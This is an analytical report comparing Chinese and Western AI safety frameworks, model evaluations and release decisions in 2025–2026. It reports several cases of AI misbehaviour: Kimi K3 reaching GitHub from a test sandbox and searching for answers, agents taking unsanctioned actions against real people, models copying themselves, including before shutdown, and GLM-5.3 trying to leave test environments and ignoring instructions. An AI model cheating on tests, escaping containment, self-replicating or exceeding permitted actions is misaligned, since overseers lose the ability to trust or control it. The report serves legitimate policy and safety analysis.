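Another objection is that the index favors companies that publish the kinds of documents Western labs publish. For example, five of the ten indicators on information sharing concern voluntary cooperation: joining the G7's reporting scheme, the European code of practice and the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's own survey, and supporting a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. China is not a member of the G7 or the European Union, so a Chinese company has less reason to join their schemes. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure.

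This bias probably explains only part of the gap. Mistral, a European company that could easily have written Western documents, still came last. Published thresholds are also useful in any country, because without them nobody outside a company can check whether it has crossed its own limit.

Western labs have weakened their most demanding safety promise, which is the best argument against a simple contrast between Chinese and Western commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Whether it considers pausing now depends on what its competitors do. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

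The promise to stop was the main commitment that the Seoul signatories had made and the Chinese signatories had not. The two sides have therefore converged further since Singer wrote, partly because Western labs moved towards the weaker position, and they now differ much less on whether a lab would actually stop. Western labs still disclose more about their tests and thresholds, which outsiders can use to hold them to account.

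### What a copied document can reveal

Similar wording shows that whoever wrote the later document had read the earlier one, but not that they had looked at the evidence behind it. For example, CAICT's January 2026 report advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and offers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a model. It cites the framework's second version but describes the four risk categories and four risk levels from the first. One of those categories is persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from the second version. Someone at CAICT apparently reused the older description without checking it against the new document.

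A lab can copy another lab's procedure and still reach its own conclusions. If DeepSeek adopted Anthropic's bioweapons threshold word for word but ran its own experiments, it would share any mistake in the threshold but not mistakes in Anthropic's experiments. A lab could also copy a document only to reassure foreign customers or its own regulator. The Chinese signatories wrote that keeping their promises was "key to earning the trust of the global community", which is a reason to sign regardless of what they believed about the risks.

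The changes people make to a borrowed document are more informative than the parts they keep, but rarely reveal a risk estimate. The Chinese signatories left out the duty to stop, probably for economic reasons. Z.ai and Concordia AI asked for more cautious triggers for open weights because they had considered how a familiar danger changes when a developer loses control of its model. This is the clearest case here of Chinese authors adding their own reasoning, and Western labs could learn from it even though the underlying red and yellow lines are partly borrowed.

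The absence of a published framework reveals even less about a lab's judgment. DeepSeek may not have published one because it considers severe risks unlikely, keeps its plans private or expects the government to decide. The index criticizes all three Chinese companies for deferring to government guidance on the most extreme risks. If they do, their apparent agreement may reflect only the regulator's judgment. Western pledges that depend on competitors' behavior are similarly hard for outsiders to interpret, because a lab that goes ahead may be responding to a rival's decision rather than its own test results.

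## Do Chinese and Western tests of the same models agree?

Testing a model requires running it and observing what it does, whereas a company can copy a safety document without looking at any evidence. When a Chinese team and a Western team test the same model, their judgments are therefore close to independent. If their findings differ, at least one team has probably missed something.

Most published tests don't come from the labs that built the models, though. They come from universities, nonprofits, security companies and state bodies such as CAICT. If Shanghai AI Laboratory finds that a Qwen model can break into a server, Alibaba, which built the model, may already have known, may disagree, or may never have checked. The Chinese companies publish too little of their own testing to show which. Comparing tests can therefore show whether Chinese and Western evaluators make the same errors,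 but this is only indirect evidence about the labs' own judgment.

### Shanghai's tests of both sides' models

For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten were Western, from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The laboratory did not include any of its own models.

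No model was in the red zone, where developers should suspend work. Every model was in the green zone for hacking. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's opinions. Only some reasoning models, both Chinese and American, were in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication (setting up a working copy of themselves). Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it wanted more detailed study before drawing a firmer conclusion.

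Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models for the February 2026 update, eight Chinese and five Western, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one kind of hacking test, a model solves puzzles by finding hidden text on a computer system. In the other kind, it has to carry out a whole simulated attack in one of 32 environments. The models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They were bad at correcting their own mistakes, so they tended to succeed on the first try or not at all.

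The update also reports some less familiar results. When 1–5% of a model's training data was faulty, the model became dishonest about unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues also found that agents which expand their own memory and write their own tools can pick up unsafe shortcuts in the process. Reminding these agents to be safe gave only superficial protection.

Many of the tools used in these tests are Western. The hacking puzzles come from CyBench, developed at Stanford University. For the 2025 report, the laboratory ran complex tasks on Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Liu and colleagues also borrow Google's distinction between AI that helps a human attacker and AI that attacks by itself, and they justify the update partly with measurements by METR, an American evaluation group. However, the simulated attacks come from PACEbench, which the laboratory expanded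 itself, and the work on self-modifying agents does not copy a standard Western test.

If CyBench puzzle scores poorly predict how well models can carry out real attacks, the Shanghai lab will misjudge hacking risk in the same direction as any Western lab that relies on those scores. PACEbench could reveal this error, but only if someone compares how the two tests rank the models.

### A risk monitor and an anonymous report card

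Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor gives models a risk index in each of four areas. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest index reached by any model rose over a year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. The hacking risk of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then declined. The GPT and Claude models are among the most capable in the world, so an index that rates their risk as low must give a lot of weight to safeguards. The Chinese organization that published this finding also had no patriotic reason to do so. But American labs have spent years training their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a test that rewards refusals will favor those models whether or not refusing is the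 best protection.

Concordia's later reports describe a worsening situation. According to the headline of its May 2026 report, as listed by AI Safety in China, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But it had launched a second version of the monitor on 19 July, and new tests can change scores even when the risk hasn't changed. The August figures are comparable with the 2025 ones only if Concordia rescored the older models.

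CAICT's tests cover only Chinese models. In July 2025 it examined 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high. Although CAICT is a state think tank, it rated 11 of these 15 leading Chinese models medium risk or worse. It published most of its results without the models' names, so a Western evaluator could download and test the same models but couldn't tell whether it agreed with CAICT about any particular one.

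CAICT did name the model in some of its results. Working with Ant Group, a financial technology company, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's chains of reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and it called this a new type of content security risk. A Western tester would be unlikely to look for that. But a model's reasoning may contain material that its final answer leaves out, which matters well beyond censorship.

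In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results under it, according to AI Safety in China, covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many had trouble refusing malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, so CAICT had added loss of control before publishing any measurements of it.

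Companies choose whether to register for these tests, and those that pass receive certificates, so they have a reason to enter the models they expect to do well. CAICT also works with the industry alliance whose members it tests. A Chinese developer can avoid such tests altogether, because China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards, according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan.

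*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from another Chinese group, the Beijing institute led by Zeng Yi, presents a framework for testing frontier risks. Several Chinese institutions now run such tests, and they appear to have disagreed with each other about self-replication.

### What Britain and the United States found in Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two agencies published preliminary results, which covered only hacking, on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

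They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
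| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher than Kimi K3 |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | (not given) | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | (not given) | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, so Kimi K3 was an improvement for open models but well behind the American frontier. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better guide to the gap. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

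Kimi K3 also differed from the American models in its safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting the attacks. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers had to switch off the developers' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The figures in the table therefore compare what the models can do, and understate how differently they would respond to an ordinary user asking for help with an attack.

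AISI also measured how far open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trail closed ones in hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI's first public analysis of this gap found it had narrowed during the year. The narrowing fits what Concordia found in August.

### Who ran the test that Kimi K3 escaped?

In early August 2026, news outlets reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government test environment. *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say* (Avcioglu, 2026) says that AISI operated the environment. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, based on a Reuters report, says only that AISI developed it. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), an early version of Bloomberg's story, does not specify who operated it.

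Frontier Security, an American start-up, ran the test with AISI's free Inspect software, and AISI took no part, according to a fuller version of the Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026). AISI had done its own evaluation of Kimi K3 two weeks earlier, so the two are easy to confuse.

Frontier Security had expected the test environment to be closed. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes how the model found that it could reach GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where it downloaded the test's files and searched them for answers. The model did not attack anyone. Frontier Security blamed both a leak in the environment and the model, which it said lacked the internal restraint not to use the leak. AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software.

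Both explanations can be partly right. The network settings allowed some outside connections, so the model did not have to break through a barrier, and "escape" is a strong word for what happened. But the model still cheated once it had the chance. Frontier Security's remark about missing guardrails does not establish whether an American model would have behaved better in the same environment.

An incident at AISI is a reason for caution about the comparison. In late July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Both models are American, and their actions were more serious than looking up the answers. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking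 filters, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. These conditions differ from Frontier Security's, so the two incidents cannot show which country's models are more restrained.

Reuters has counted at least 20 studies of deceptive behavior in agents built on Chinese models. These studies show that the problem is not confined to American models, but their number is weak evidence of how common it is. Chinese models with open weights are cheap and easy for outside researchers to study, so they would attract many studies even if they deceived people no more often than closed models do.

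The Kimi K3 incident also makes high scores harder to trust, because a model may have found the answers online. If a Chinese and a Western evaluator ran Inspect with the same faulty settings, both would overestimate the model's hacking ability.

### Fudan's early alarm about self-replication

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI models could already replicate themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own, stronger models could not, and had given them the lowest level of risk.

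The researchers gave each model a command line and a program that repeatedly prompted it to explain the situation, identify what was missing, plan three steps ahead and choose an action. They then told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine of ten. Neither model refused in any trial. In one failed attempt, a model identified a possible conflict with another program and shut down the software it was running on.

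The choice of models matters because a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 runs on its developer's servers. An agent built on o1 can copy its own program but not the model, and OpenAI could stop every copy by switching off the servers. Llama and Qwen have open weights, so an agent built on either can copy the model too. Pan and colleagues had therefore found a danger that tests of closed models would tend to miss. It applies to open-weight models, which Chinese labs like to publish.

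Their conclusions go much further than the experiment. They warn that AI systems could take over more computers, "form an AI species" and work together against humans. The experiment is good evidence that the models could copy themselves, but it provides no evidence that they would try to without being told. In the trials, people put all the necessary files in the models' starting folder, supplied powerful hardware with room for a second copy, and told the models to copy themselves. The models didn't have to steal their own weights, earn money for computing power or hide from anyone. In a further scenario, a model copied itself before it was shut down, but only because the researchers had added code that ordered it to.

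It also does not prove that OpenAI and Google were wrong about their own models. Pan and colleagues say they mostly followed the two companies' methods but improved the planning program. The models they tested may have succeeded because of better planning or because the task was easier, and nobody can tell without testing o1 on the same task. In a March 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the Fudan group says the results differ because earlier evaluations tested separate parts of the task, while its own tested the whole process.

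Later Chinese tests reported less risk. In December 2024, Fudan University in Shanghai had announced that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had passed a red line. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory included both in a test of 18 models. The only models it moved into the yellow zone for self-replication were reasoning models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are not reasoning models, so they stayed in the green zone, which meant the laboratory judged that they needed only routine monitoring.

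Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan may simply define self-replication differently. The laboratory defines it as copying to other machines or clusters without human supervision. The trials Fudan counted took place on a single machine, although its researchers had earlier seen a model copy itself to a second machine over a local network. If the laboratory had seen the same copying and considered it harmless, the two risk estimates would differ because of what each group thinks happens after the copying, and more trials would not resolve that.

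Western evaluators have since become more worried about the same abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes improvement in the skills a model would need to evade human control. This supports Fudan's view that these skills are improving, but not its claim that models had already crossed a red line in 2024.

The Fudan paper does fairly well on the four checks for independence. The researchers ran their own experiments and reached the opposite conclusion from the American labs, though they had mostly borrowed those labs' method. But they were academics, who gain attention from an alarming result and lose no sales. Alibaba, which had built the model with the higher success rate, did not issue the warning.

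In smaller cases, Chinese researchers have found problems in Chinese models. A Peking University group found that DeepSeek R1 could get stuck in endless reasoning when given random characters or a harmless-looking question about the distance between two paths in a tree. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to trick it. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium, but it is unclear whose tests he had in mind.

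### Comparing the verdicts

In these tests, no single version of a model received both a Chinese and a Western assessment of the same danger. The closest comparisons involve different models or different generations of a model.

| Danger | Chinese finding | Western finding | Overlap in models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | Models fail attacks that need long planning (Liu and colleagues, February 2026) | Kimi K3 completes a long attack in 1 of 10 attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026) | Kimi K2 in one, Kimi K3 in the other |
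| Weak safeguards | GPT and Claude have the lowest risk indices (Concordia, first report) | Kimi K3's safeguards do not stop attempted attacks (UK AISI / CAISI) | None established |
| Self-replication | Red line passed (Fudan, 2024); most models in the green zone (Shanghai, 2025) | Lowest risk level (OpenAI and Google, 2024) | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, in the two Chinese tests only |

The two sides' findings on hacking are compatible because models improved a lot between early 2026 and July. The Shanghai testers may have been right about Kimi K2, and the British and American testers right about Kimi K3. Both sides also seem to rate the leading American models' safeguards above those of at least some Chinese models. This agreement is more informative than most because Concordia is Chinese, but both sides judge a safeguard largely by whether it makes the model refuse. The clearest disagreement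 was on self-replication, and it was as much among the Shanghai testers as between China and the West.

Agreement of this kind could mean that both sides are right, or that their tests share a flaw. Two tests' scores would have a correlation of 0.8 across many models if real differences in danger accounted for 80% of the variation in each test's scores and the rest was error the tests don't share. They would have the same correlation if real differences accounted for 50%, a shared flaw for 30%, and unshared error for the rest. Evaluators cannot distinguish these cases from the scores alone, however many models they test.

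A Chinese team and a Western team could find out more by exchanging tests. Each would build a test for the same danger without seeing the other's. Both teams would then run both tests on the same downloaded model, with the same computing budget and the same safeguards switched on or off, and record their verdicts before comparing them. If the results depended mainly on which test was used, the disagreement would come from the method. If one team consistently drew more dangerous behavior from the model with either test, the difference would come from skill or effort, as it may have when Fudan improved the planning program.

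Even this would not reveal what both teams had missed. To measure that, somebody would have to train models with hidden dangerous behaviors and ask both teams to find them. If each team missed five of 20 such models and their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same model in 1.25 cases on average. If they missed the same five, either they would share a blind spot or those behaviors would be unusually hard to find. Adding a second Western team would help to tell which. If the first Western team's misses overlapped less with the Chinese team's than with the second Western team's, the Chinese team would be adding something that another Western team could not.

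Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, proposed in March 2026 that countries explore recognizing each other's evaluation results. This would save companies from repeating the same tests and might build trust. But if Britain accepted a Shanghai certificate without running its own test, the model would be judged once instead of twice.

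## How did labs on each side decide whether to release models with strong hacking ability?

In 2026 Anthropic and Z.ai each built a model that could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic still hadn't released its model to the public seven months later. Z.ai held back its model's weights for about two weeks and then let anyone download them.

### April: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

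Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to the model for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Chmura expected the model to increase risk by shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack.

Anthropic's April decision seems to have been mostly its own, since the American government's restrictions came later. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release. The intelligence firm RANE says it did so after Amazon reported that researchers had got around Mythos 5's safeguards. By August the government was reviewing frontier models as part of their release, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese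 Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Later American releases therefore reflect the government's judgment as well as the lab's.

The decision also went against Anthropic's immediate interest, since the company gave up sales of its strongest model. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because Anthropic could still sell its other models, and being known to have a model too powerful to sell is good publicity.

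### August: Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai had released the weights of its previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June with no safety delay. Dataconomy reports that paying subscribers had received the model three days earlier, and that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, called the release partly a response to recent restrictions on American AI services. In the same month, Tang told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

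Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said the model's new abilities could help defenders find and fix weaknesses sooner but also created "clear dual-use risks", meaning that attackers could use them too (quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai therefore planned to have selected security partners evaluate the model first, then broaden access, and publish the complete weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, it planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions at first to selected partners and verified users.

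Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026).

In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says that it "developed faster than we expected". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practice security tasks in controlled environments so that it would get better at finding flaws. Z.ai must therefore have expected the model to improve at hacking, though perhaps not so quickly.

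The delay was also less strict than the phrase "staged release" suggests. Interconnects reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use GLM-5.3 on the day it was announced. Z.ai set a date for releasing the weights before it had finished the evaluations, and its stated plan was to release them once the evaluations were complete, whatever the results. In Seoul in 2024, the company had promised to set limits in advance and to hold back any model that exceeded them.

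Z.ai released the weights in August. After that, it could no longer control how people used the model, as it had acknowledged on the day of the announcement.

### How close were the two models?

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and published the results in September. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (14%). If all the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time.

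In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had failed all 100.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | American comparison | Limit of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September | 50 of 410 working exploits | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | One kind of software; the comparison model dates from April |
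| CAISI, September | About four months behind | The US frontier | A single estimate from several tests |
| Irregular, October | 3 of 13 simulated attacks completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 | The two tests were not identical |
| Z.ai, August | ExploitBench score of 54.4% | Fable 5: 78.0% | The developer's own figures |

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI, the American government's testing center, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The four-month lag fits Anthropic's result, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It also fits CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the June model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Z.ai therefore stayed about four months behind the American frontier.

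Irregular, an AI security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on attacks with many stages, such as moving from machine to machine through a network. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that the model's three successes were the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Each success means that GLM-5.3 completed an attack at least once, possibly after many failures, so the results show what it could do with repeated tries but are little evidence of how reliably it could do it.

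Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But all eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%, so the test barely distinguishes them. The models differed much more on ExploitGym, which requires them to build attacks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 was close to the model that Anthropic had held back in April, but well behind the best American models of August.

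Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and it used its findings to call for governments to test models like GLM-5.3 independently. But by publishing them, Anthropic also admitted that a freely downloadable model nearly matched the one it had restricted, and it said its capability findings were broadly consistent with CAISI's. CAISI isn't neutral either, because it belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. Z.ai has mixed incentives, because high scores attract customers but also invite restrictions.

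Outside tests also found GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse weak.

Alex Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Alibaba published a comparison in late September of its newest Qwen model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its test environment in search of answers. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, but it reported that Qwen made such attempts too. Irregular, a Western tester, separately found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after researchers had told it not to. The two findings support each other only loosely because they involve different kinds of rule-breaking, but both testers caught the same model ignoring limits.

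### Why two weeks for one and seven months for the other?

Anthropic and Z.ai don't seem to have disagreed much about what their models could do. Z.ai published its own model's high scores and warned about them. The companies could still have made different risk estimates, because the harm from a release depends on when it happens. In April, a public Mythos Preview would have reached attackers before most defenders had anything comparable. By August, Project Glasswing had been running for four months, and American companies were selling strong models with safeguards. Z.ai could reasonably have expected less extra harm from its release than Anthropic would have expected from selling Mythos Preview in April, but it didn't publish any such estimate.

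Z.ai may also have had a higher risk tolerance. It announced the release date before finishing its evaluations, so a worse result would apparently have led it to strengthen safeguards but not to withhold the weights. That is equally consistent with accepting a lot of risk and with being under pressure to release quickly, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a published risk limit.

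The evidence on incentives is better. Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between its January stock-market listing and late June, and Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, thinks its benchmark scores directly affect the share price. He also thinks Z.ai usually releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, much of the Chinese labs' apparent closeness to the frontier comes from skipping that wait, and they would lose the advantage if they delayed releases for long. American labs have been able to wait because demand for their existing models was so strong.

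Z.ai was less able to delay a release. eWeek reports that Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, described the company as being on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing".

A two-week delay in releasing weights costs a lab like Z.ai very little and may even earn it money. Once the weights are out, other companies can host the model and compete on price. Until then, anyone who wants it has to buy it from Z.ai. GLM-5.2's subscribers got access three days before everyone else, which served the same purpose, with no mention of safety. Z.ai may still have delayed GLM-5.3 for safety, since it also added safeguards and had partners test the model. But a company under commercial pressure would choose a delay of this length, and that incentive explains the length better than a difference in risk estimates does.

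### The argument over open weights

Z.ai defended its plan by saying that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs an "open shield". With GLM-5.3, it launched a service that scans open-source code for flaws and a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 projects, including the Linux kernel.

Cheap, open models also help defenders. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said that his engineers had tested GLM-5.3 for finding bugs and that he expected its low cost to be a boon for security work. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after its break-in because the safeguards on American models made them decline to help. An open model is useful in an emergency because its developer can't cut off a defender whose questions look like an attacker's. A bank can also run an open model on its own computers without sending its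 code to a company in Beijing or San Francisco.

A column in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their computer systems. If equally capable open models are bound to appear within months, a lab that withholds its own model only delays bad actors' access to these abilities.

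For Chinese labs, openness is also a business strategy. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that these labs gave up revenue by publishing their weights but gained trust, recognition and users around the world. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that open models have spread abroad without an export license. Rakuten's largest model in Japan, for example, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. A lab with this strategy would have reason to publish its weights even if it thought the danger was serious.

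Anthropic replies that once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't keep the safeguards in place. It agrees that defenders need capable models, but wants their access to be controlled. It says the defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

Anthropic is also worried about how little an attack can cost. In one experiment, it gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

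Z.ai's scanning service partly supports Anthropic's case. Open-source maintainers can use it without downloading anything, so Z.ai could have offered them much of the benefit while keeping the weights private. The weights themselves most help defenders who can't share their code or whom closed providers turn away. Project Glasswing helps only organizations that Anthropic selects, which are unlikely to include a small company in Jakarta.

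The two sides disagree mostly about speed. Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone has written a fix and every user has installed it, while an attacker needs only one system that hasn't been updated. A model that finds flaws equally well for both may help attackers more at first. The benefit to defenders lasts longer, because a flaw stays fixed. Neither company has published an estimate of the net effect.

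Hackers already use open models in real attacks. In August, researchers at the security company Dream described an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. In October, CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Neither case involves GLM-5.3, however, and the hackers might have been able to do the same with other tools.

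Z.ai's release also illustrates the unilateralist's curse, since Anthropic's caution could keep models with this level of hacking ability from being widely available only until one other lab released one.

### Beijing's draft export rules

The Chinese government was considering restrictions before GLM-5.3 existed. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), officials had been meeting companies behind closed doors since June to discuss limits on foreign access to advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. Reuters reported the meetings on 7 July. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Companies reportedly warned that tighter controls would slow innovation and make Chinese AI less popular abroad (TechRepublic, *China Considers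 Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*).

On 17 July, Xi Jinping urged the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China (2026) reports, but he warned about AI's risks in the same speech.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of some of these, including AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Companies would need a license to export others, including the weights and other core technology of the most advanced general models.

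ChinaTalk explains that a model would need a license if it passed any one of three thresholds:

- It took at least 10^26 calculations to train. The largest Chinese models so far have used about a fifth of that.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models since mid-2024 do, including Kimi K3, but none from Z.ai or DeepSeek.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, a specialized skill, usage or safety.

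The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule. The rule covers models that pass the size or ranking threshold and were also trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

China's Ministry of Commerce justified its proposed AI export controls with security concerns similar to Washington's. A spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* warned that AI able to write and modify malicious code by itself could threaten national security, and "the shared security of humanity", if non-state actors got hold of it. But the proposed list also covers solar panels, gene therapies and chip designs, and ChinaTalk sees the rules for frontier models as mainly a way to protect China's intellectual property. The draft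 is therefore ambiguous evidence of how dangerous Beijing thinks hacking models are, since a government might also stop exporting a technology because it is valuable.

The draft did not end open weights. It would not cover technology already in the public domain, including GLM-5.3, and the ministry promised automatic licenses for open-source development. Concordia AI also concluded that the controls did not mean the end of open weights. Shortly before the draft, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China had said in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about managing open releases.

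China's proposed export controls gave labs new reasons to hesitate before releasing model weights. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Access through websites and programming interfaces would remain unrestricted, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). For a large model, selling access would therefore become simpler than giving away the weights.

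### Weaker attackers by November

By mid-November, several Chinese labs had begun limiting the hacking ability of the models they released. The reporters Ding and Anderson found that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Recent models from both companies, and from Alibaba, were worse at attacking and better at defending. Alibaba also launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights.

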